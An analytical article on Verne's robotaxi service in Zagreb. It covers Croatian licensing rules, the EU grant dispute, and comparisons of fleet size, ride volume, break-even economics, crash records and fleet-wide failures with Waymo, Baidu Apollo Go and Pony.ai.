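To sell driverless rides, Verne needs a licence from the transport ministry as well as permission to test. Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu* (2024), the companion bill on road transport, treats automated passenger transport as a separate licensed business, which only a company registered in Croatia may run, and only in a defined area. The company must have a qualified transport manager and a remote operator. Passengers order through an app that shows the maximum price and planned route in advance.

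On 26 June 2026, the government sent parliament a bill that would add to these rules, *Prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu u cestovnom prometu* (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, 2026). The bill is mainly about ordinary taxis, but one provision would let the transport minister set out how companies test passenger services with fully automated vehicles. Besides testing the car, testing a service also means showing that the company can pick people up, help them during the ride and deal with a breakdown.

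### The city's proposal

The national laws let local authorities choose the streets, with the interior ministry's consent. According to Večernji.hr's *Stižu nova pravila za robotaksije u Zagrebu!*, a city must also approve the transport business itself, but first it has to regulate how self-driving cars may use its streets. Zagreb had not yet set those rules when Verne began its tests.

The city's proposal adds one point and one article to its decision on traffic. Fully automated vehicles could use any public road covered by that decision that is open to motor vehicles. According to tportal, the proposal does not restrict them to particular streets, corridors or districts. It also sets no maximum number of vehicles and no date for commercial driverless rides to start.

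The rule is generous to Verne, because a list of approved streets would have forced it to go back to the city every time it wanted to expand. But the city would have no limit on robotaxi numbers to enforce if the cars began to clog the centre. The London Assembly's transport committee wants that kind of power for London. This is hardly urgent with 30 cars, and a later city government could amend the decision again.

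The rule would apply to every operator, including Verne's competitors, so Verne's lead would then rest on its experience, maps and licence. Verne would still need the ministry's licence and the city's approval for its business, and it would have to show that the cars could handle the new streets, so the change would not put driverless cars on every street at once.

### Half the EU grant, and a new funding round

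Verne had received €89.7 million of EU recovery money to develop its two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and the work was due by the end of August. In October SAFU, the Croatian agency that handles the money, was still assessing whether Verne had met the project's goals. It would then decide whether Verne had to repay any of the money.

Pejković offered to return the full amount if necessary. He said that the driverless service had nothing to do with the grant and that private investors were paying for it. His account fits the terms of the grant and weakens the suspicion that Verne rushed into the Uber deal in March to satisfy the EU. But by October he had good reason to present the successful project as separate from the one under review.

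The outcome is hard to predict. Verne has built 60 prototypes with the money, but it has not delivered the promised fleet of two-seaters in Zagreb or achieved Level 5 automation. In October it was still working on the two-seater and hoped to put it on the road one day.

Full repayment would cost Verne €89.7 million, about 60% of the more than €150 million it had attracted from investors by October. That total was up from a little over €104 million in late 2025, but Verne must already have spent much of it on staff, cars and prototypes. Its offer to repay therefore depends on its ability to raise more.

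Pejković announced a new funding round that he expected to be much larger than the earlier ones. He said that existing investors Uber, Kia and a Saudi investment fund were ready to put in more, and that new investors were interested. In March, Uber had only "intended" to invest, but it had apparently done so by October. The new money was meant for expansion to other cities. If SAFU demands the whole grant back, Verne may have to use part of the round to repay it, or persuade its investors to pay for both.

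## How far Europe is behind the United States and China

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Baidu's Apollo Go began selling driverless rides in Wuhan in August 2022, according to *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Verne expects to start selling driverless rides in Zagreb in 2027. If it does, Europe will reach this stage six or seven years after the United States and about five years after China. Zagreb's service is also much smaller. In September 2026, Waymo's California cars completed as many rides in two and a half hours as the Zagreb service had in its first six months.

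### Cities, cars and rides

The city counts that companies publish mean little. Baidu counted 30 cities for Apollo Go in October 2026, including London, where it was still testing. WeRide's figure of more than 60 covers its whole business, which also includes buses and delivery vans. Sources differ even on Waymo's count, which includes only places where it sells rides. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) gives 13 metropolitan areas after an expansion on 1 September, while *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives 14.

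Cars and rides are better measures, though no two companies report them in the same way.

| Company | Early 2026 | Latest figures | Operation without a safety operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 3,000 cars; over 400,000 paid rides a week (February) | About 4,000 cars (October); 357,000 rides a week in California alone (September) | All public rides |
| Baidu Apollo Go | 3.4 million rides in the last quarter of 2025, or about 259,000 a week; fleet size undisclosed | 34 million km driven from July to September | All of the 3.4 million rides |
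| Pony.ai | Over 1,100 cars (end of 2025) | 2,768 cars (30 September) | In its main Chinese cities |
| WeRide | Just over 1,000 cars (January) | Over 1,800 cars (31 July) | In some cities |
| Verne, Zagreb | Not yet open | About 27 rides a day from April to mid-October | Test rides only |

The best ride data come from the California Public Utilities Commission, which requires Waymo to report its operations in the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1.53 million driverless rides in September, a record and 50% more than a year earlier.

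Waymo's national ride total can be estimated from its fleet size or its mileage. Herger reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles, and Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the whole fleet at roughly 4,000. If cars elsewhere were as busy as those in California, Waymo would be completing about 680,000 rides a week. The estimate from mileage is lower. California accounted for 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, about two-thirds of the 50 million that Waymo adds every quarter according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre y ahora prepara* (2026). Scaling up the Californian rides by that share gives about 535,000 a week. Herger asks in a headline whether the total might be 4 million a month, but that looks too high, because each car outside California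 would have to complete about 43 rides a day.

Apollo Go was close behind Waymo at the start of the year. Baidu (2026) reported a weekly peak of over 300,000 driverless rides in late 2025, although it called them "operational" rides and did not say that every passenger paid. In May, Baidu (2026) still reported triple-digit growth in driverless rides for the first quarter. By November, the results that 杨 (2026) summarises in *百度Q3财报* included the distance driven and a growth rate for Shenzhen, but no ride total. Apollo Go drove about 34 million kilometres worldwide in the third quarter, while Waymo drove 54 million in California alone. The loss of Apollo Go's most important city at the end of March probably explains much of the difference.

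Pony.ai is growing fastest. Pony AI (2026) reported 1,975 robotaxis with its second-quarter results. Its third-quarter filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), lists 2,768 at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. Between those two counts, the fleet grew by at least 60 cars a week, twice the number planned for Zagreb's entire fleet.

In March 2026 Parodi described Tesla as a challenger to Waymo because of its factories and money. At that time Tesla offered rides in Austin, where it had begun in January to run some cars without an employee inside, and in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area cars were not robotaxis, because an employee sat in the driver's seat and supervised a Level 2 system. Tesla published neither its number of weekly rides nor its number of driverless cars, so it could not be reliably compared with Waymo.

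### How busy each car is

Fleet size explains only part of the gap between Zagreb and the leaders. Zagreb's 27 rides a day, divided among the roughly ten cars it had in spring, come to fewer than three per car. Waymo's 51,000 daily rides in California, divided among some 2,100 cars, come to about 24 per car. Pony.ai reported 23 a day for each car in Shenzhen in February. Both figures are about eight times Zagreb's.

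This doesn't show that people in Zagreb are uninterested, because until August passengers needed Verne's approval and thousands were waiting for it. The cars also ran for only 14 hours a day and were thinly spread. San Francisco has about one Waymo for every 0.7 square kilometres, compared with one car for every 9 in Zagreb in April. A customer who sees a ten-minute wait will often order something else, so a very small fleet loses rides that a larger one would get.

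虎嗅网 argues that once a fleet covers the busy parts of a city, each new car takes some of its customers from the others. This may already be happening in California, where Waymo drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but completed 3% fewer rides. The share of miles without a rider rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Hubbard gives other possible reasons. Waymo may have been moving cars into new territory, and it was only gradually returning to motorways after a pause. Still, a company that plans 2,000 cars for Europe has to consider how many each city can keep busy.

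### What break-even means

Pony.ai says its cars have broken even in Guangzhou since November 2025 and in Shenzhen since February 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026), this means that a car's fares cover depreciation of the vehicle and its driving equipment, charging, maintenance, remote assistance, insurance and ground staff. The definition excludes head-office research and development, the cost of launching in a new city, and expansion abroad.

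In Shenzhen, a car took in an average of 338 yuan (about $50) a day. If it cost 230,000 yuan, the price Pony.ai hopes to reach in 2027, and lasted five years, depreciation would be 126 yuan a day. To break even, the car's other direct costs could then be at most 212 yuan (about $32) a day. That is possible only if the car has no safety operator and needs very little attention from people outside it.

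Each of the 23 rides brought in less than 15 yuan, or about €1.90, which was enough to cover the direct costs of a car in Shenzhen. Verne's introductory fare was almost the same, at €1.99, but it lost money in Zagreb, where the car completed fewer than three rides a day with a paid operator on board.

The costs this definition leaves out are far larger than the surplus it measures. Pony.ai spent $60 million on research and development in the third quarter, according to 凤凰网's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026). Spread over all its robotaxis, that is about $236 per car per day, nearly five times what a car in Shenzhen earned in fares. Some of the spending was for self-driving lorries, so this figure slightly overstates the cost per robotaxi. But the whole company's gross profit was $7.9 million, against operating expenses of $76.6 million. If every robotaxi earned $10 a day more than its direct costs,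 Pony.ai would need about 83,000 of them to cover those expenses.

Pony.ai's American shares fell from $14.50 at the end of 2025 to $3.70 after the November results. Like Pony.ai, WeRide is losing money, as 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026) reports, although 45.7% of its revenue now comes from abroad, where its margins are higher.

Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue is also a poor guide to demand, because it combines passengers' fares with payments for cars delivered to partners, which count as revenue whether or not anyone rides in the cars. The total rose 165% in a year to $17.8 million. Pony.ai does not publish the split, but it says that fare revenue grew by almost 400%.

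In Europe, Pony.ai leaves most of the cost of owning and running the cars to its partners, as Chinese robotaxi companies generally do abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). If the cars in Zagreb stay idle, Verne bears most of the loss.

Break-even can also be temporary, as Baidu's experience in Wuhan shows. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said in August 2025 that Apollo Go's cars were breaking even there. Its sixth-generation car cost 204,600 yuan, 60% less than the one before, and demand was strong. Seven months later the Wuhan service stopped taking paid orders, and the cars kept losing value while earning nothing. KrASIA's *Baidu Q4 results show legacy declines offset by AI growth* had already raised the question of whether the Wuhan result would carry over to more expensive countries.

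### One car for one day in Europe

Fares, wages and vehicle prices are all higher in Europe than in Shenzhen. A simple calculation for one car in Zagreb shows which difference matters most.

Suppose the car runs 14 hours a day and completes 20 rides, slightly fewer than Pony.ai's cars complete in Shenzhen. Each ride costs €7, close to the price of a short ride with an established Zagreb taxi firm. After 25% value-added tax and an assumed 20% commission for the booking app, €4.48 per ride is left. The car costs €60,000, including its self-driving equipment, and lasts five years. Electricity, cleaning, repairs and insurance cost €40 a day. Staff cost €12 an hour, and one person in the operations centre or depot is enough for ten cars.

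Suppose a richer city where each ride leaves €10 after tax and commission, staff cost €25 an hour and running costs are €60 a day. The car, its hours and its number of rides are the same.

| Euros per car per day | Zagreb, driverless | Zagreb, with operator | Richer city, driverless | Richer city, with operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 20 rides | 90 | 90 | 200 | 200 |
| Car | −33 | −33 | −33 | −33 |
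| Running costs | −40 | −40 | −60 | −60 |
| Shared staff | −17 | −17 | −35 | −35 |
| Safety operator | 0 | −168 | 0 | −350 |
| Result | 0 | −168 | 72 | −278 |

The on-board operator costs more than everything else put together. With an operator in the car, a Zagreb robotaxi would need 58 rides a day to break even, or one every 14 to 15 minutes, including the drive to each customer. Halving the price of the car would save only about €16 a day, so cheap Chinese vehicles help, but much less than permission to remove the operator would.

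Even a driverless car in Zagreb would leave Verne no surplus to pay Pony.ai for its system, and with only three rides a day it would lose €77. In the richer city, the car would earn a surplus the two companies could share. This fits Pony.ai's plans, since the company describes a focus on markets with higher fares in its filing and mentions London and Manchester. However, a long trial with operators also costs more in a richer city.

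The assumption of one employee for ten cars may be too cautious. Waymo's staff remotely assisted its Californian cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per 100 rides. If each case took three minutes, that would be 88 hours of work a day for the whole state, which four people on duty around the clock could handle if the requests came evenly. But requests come unevenly, and staff also have to rescue, charge and clean the cars. Pony.ai's technology chief, Lou Tiancheng, says three people are enough for the daily operation of 100 robotaxis, though 虎嗅网 notes that it is unclear whether he counted remote assistance staff.

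### Waymo's crash record

The strongest evidence that a driverless car can be safer than a human driver comes from Waymo, much of it from the company's own researchers. Their 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covers 56.7 million miles driven without a safety operator in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin.

The researchers counted every crash that involved a Waymo and reached a given severity, including those that another driver caused. They calculated the human crash rate from police records and estimates of distance driven in the same areas. They left out motorways, where Waymo did not then carry the public, and gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. They also corrected for the many minor crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, human drivers would look safer than they are, because Waymo has to report even small collisions.

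Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than the human benchmark, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. The junction result makes sense because the cars do not jump red lights and can detect traffic to the side as well as ahead. The estimate for serious injuries is less certain than the others because such crashes are rare.

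A second comparison, made with the help of the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving. Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 88% lower than that of human drivers, and its rate of injury claims was 92% lower. Liability insurers usually pay only when their customer is at least partly to blame, so claims are a better measure of fault than a count of all crashes. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared with recent cars that have driver assistance, so much of its advantage cannot come from having newer cars.

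Waymo employees took part in both studies, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check much of the crash study because US regulators publish the companies' crash reports. A harder problem is that the human benchmark includes drunk and reckless drivers, so beating it does not prove that the car drives better than a sober and careful taxi driver. Neither study covered enough miles to measure deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over the distance in the larger study.

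Newer figures are consistent with this. In California, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291, even though it drove more. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable data. The state counts even slight contact, so there is no comparable figure for human drivers. Nearly half of those miles were driven without a passenger, but collisions per ride also fell, by 29%. El Español concludes that Waymo's advantage has not shrunk as the company has grown, and that Waymo now has to demonstrate that advantage abroad.

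Chinese operators publish much less safety data. At the APEC summit in November 2026, Robin Li said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC* (2026). That could be true and would be in line with Waymo's results, but there are no public crash reports like the American ones to check it against.

Insurance costs are an indirect measure of the risk of Pony.ai's robotaxis. Insuring one of its seventh-generation vehicles now costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. Premiums are better evidence than a company's description of its own record as "outstanding", because insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk. However, insurers may also offer a discount to win a fast-growing customer, and premiums cover minor bumps as well as injuries.

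The most convincing safety studies cover a different company's system from the one in Zagreb, on American streets. Pony.ai's driving in China is relevant to the cars Verne uses, but the public knows little about what happened during it.

### When a whole fleet stops

At the end of March 2026, days after the Zagreb announcement, many of Apollo Go's cars in Wuhan stopped unexpectedly, and the service suspended paid orders across the city. 虎嗅网 reports that some districts reopened after months of corrections. That is hard to reconcile with a local authority's statement to residents in November that Apollo Go was carrying out road tests in one development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial rides. Regulators also ordered other robotaxi companies to inspect themselves, and several slowed their expansion.

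San Francisco had a milder version in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Human drivers also cope badly with dark traffic lights, but they don't all make the same mistake at once. Driverless cars that share software and an operations centre can fail together. Average crash rates hardly reflect this risk, because a stalled fleet can block ambulances throughout a city without hitting anyone.

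Other incidents involved the driving itself. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, which is illegal because children may be crossing. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and the federal road safety agency opened an investigation. In spring 2026 the company halted motorway driving for more than two months, and Hubbard links this to a fall in Californian rides over the summer.

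In China, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger drove into a construction pit in Chongqing in August 2025. That December, a robotaxi from the company Hello hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, and the trial there stopped.

American regulators publish crash reports and investigations, and Waymo usually keeps operating while it fixes a fault. In China, one failure in Wuhan closed a commercial service for months, with little public explanation. Croatia's interior ministry could also halt all of Verne's driverless cars after one serious incident, and it does not have to publish its findings.

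### Why Europe started later

Europe's practice of approving vehicles before they go on sale explains some of the delay, but less than many people think. California also requires permits for driverless testing and for paid rides, yet it has more Waymos than any other state. Chinese companies need permission to remove the operator, charge fares, use particular roads and add cars. Germany has allowed driverless vehicles since 2021, but no company has opened a driverless service there. If the law had been the main obstacle, several companies would probably have been ready to start services in Germany when it changed.

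National borders explain even less about the first service. Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, and London, Paris or Berlin would be large enough for a fleet of that size. Borders become a bigger obstacle later, when a company with one working city wants to open in ten more and has to deal with a new government in most of them. They can still discourage investors at the start, because investors are also funding that later expansion.

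Funding explains the gap better. Waymo raised $5 billion in debt in September 2026, in addition to the money it gets from its shareholders. Verne had raised a little over €150 million from private investors in total, which would pay for less than nine months of Pony.ai's research and development, and Pony.ai is itself small compared with Waymo. Wayve has had far more funding than Verne and has got further than any other European developer with its own driving system.

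Companies with more money can collect more driving data. Zagreb's fleet covered just over 200,000 kilometres in the almost seven months between its launch on 8 April and the end of October. Waymo's California fleet covers that distance in about eight hours. An event that Zagreb's cars might meet once a year would happen to Waymo's cars there more than once a day, so Waymo's engineers can correct the software, check the correction within days and move on to rarer events. Simulation reduces this advantage, but engineers still need real driving to learn which situations to simulate and whether the simulated road users behave like real ones.

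Supportive local governments helped in China, where Wuhan opened its streets to driverless cars early. In San Francisco, Waymo benefited from the city's lack of a veto. The city's transport agency objected to the expansion of robotaxis in 2023, but the state regulator approved it anyway. In London, operators need Transport for London's consent, and Waymo's dates have slipped even though it has the money and the technology.

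Europe lacks a developer as advanced as Waymo or Baidu mainly because nobody there spent as much for as long. Foreign developers that already had a working system came to Europe late because permission was slow or uncertain, and because they had enough work at home. Zagreb supports this view, since Verne went from first paid rides to first driverless test rides in five months once it had a finished car from Pony.ai and a government that wanted the service.

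### The case for starting late

Europe is getting cheaper and more capable robotaxis than the first companies in the field had. Pony.ai says the components of its seventh-generation driving system cost 70% less than the previous generation's, and Baidu's car is also far cheaper than its predecessor. Verne did not have to pay for the earlier versions or wait for them to improve. Waymo, by contrast, began as a Google project in 2009 and took 11 years to offer driverless rides to the public.

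European authorities can also learn from accidents elsewhere. Before they allow a fleet without operators, they can ask how the cars behave when traffic lights go out or near a school bus or building site, and whether they can clear a junction if the operations centre fails. In San Francisco and Wuhan, such problems emerged during normal service. Starting late helps Europe much less if its authorities don't ask these questions, and the Chinese incidents are hard to learn from as long as the findings stay secret.

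Despite these savings, an operator still has to find customers, permits, depots and staff in each new city, and 虎嗅网 points out that Baidu has yet to show that it can repeat Wuhan's result elsewhere faster or more cheaply. Expanding from Guangzhou to Zagreb is unlikely to be easier than expanding between two Chinese cities. European operators also come to depend on a foreign developer, which will take a share of any profit and can decide which market gets its next cars.

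That last risk may grow. Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) lists six European countries among Waymo's intended markets, but also another dozen American cities, where opening is likely to be simpler. A developer with limited cars will send them where they can start earning soonest.

Chinese companies have a stronger reason to come to Europe, because a ride in London can bring in several times as much as one in Shenzhen. 每日经济新闻's *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026) reports that the partners' plan for more than 2,000 robotaxis covers five European cities, including Zagreb, London and Manchester. The newspaper calls the wider total of more than 4,000 cars abroad a commitment, but according to Pony.ai's own filing, those deals are under negotiation. Pony.ai has begun road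 tests in Manchester. In Zagreb, it took about ten months to go from the first tests to a driverless ride with passengers. A shorter time in Manchester would be the first good evidence that each new European city is easier than the last.
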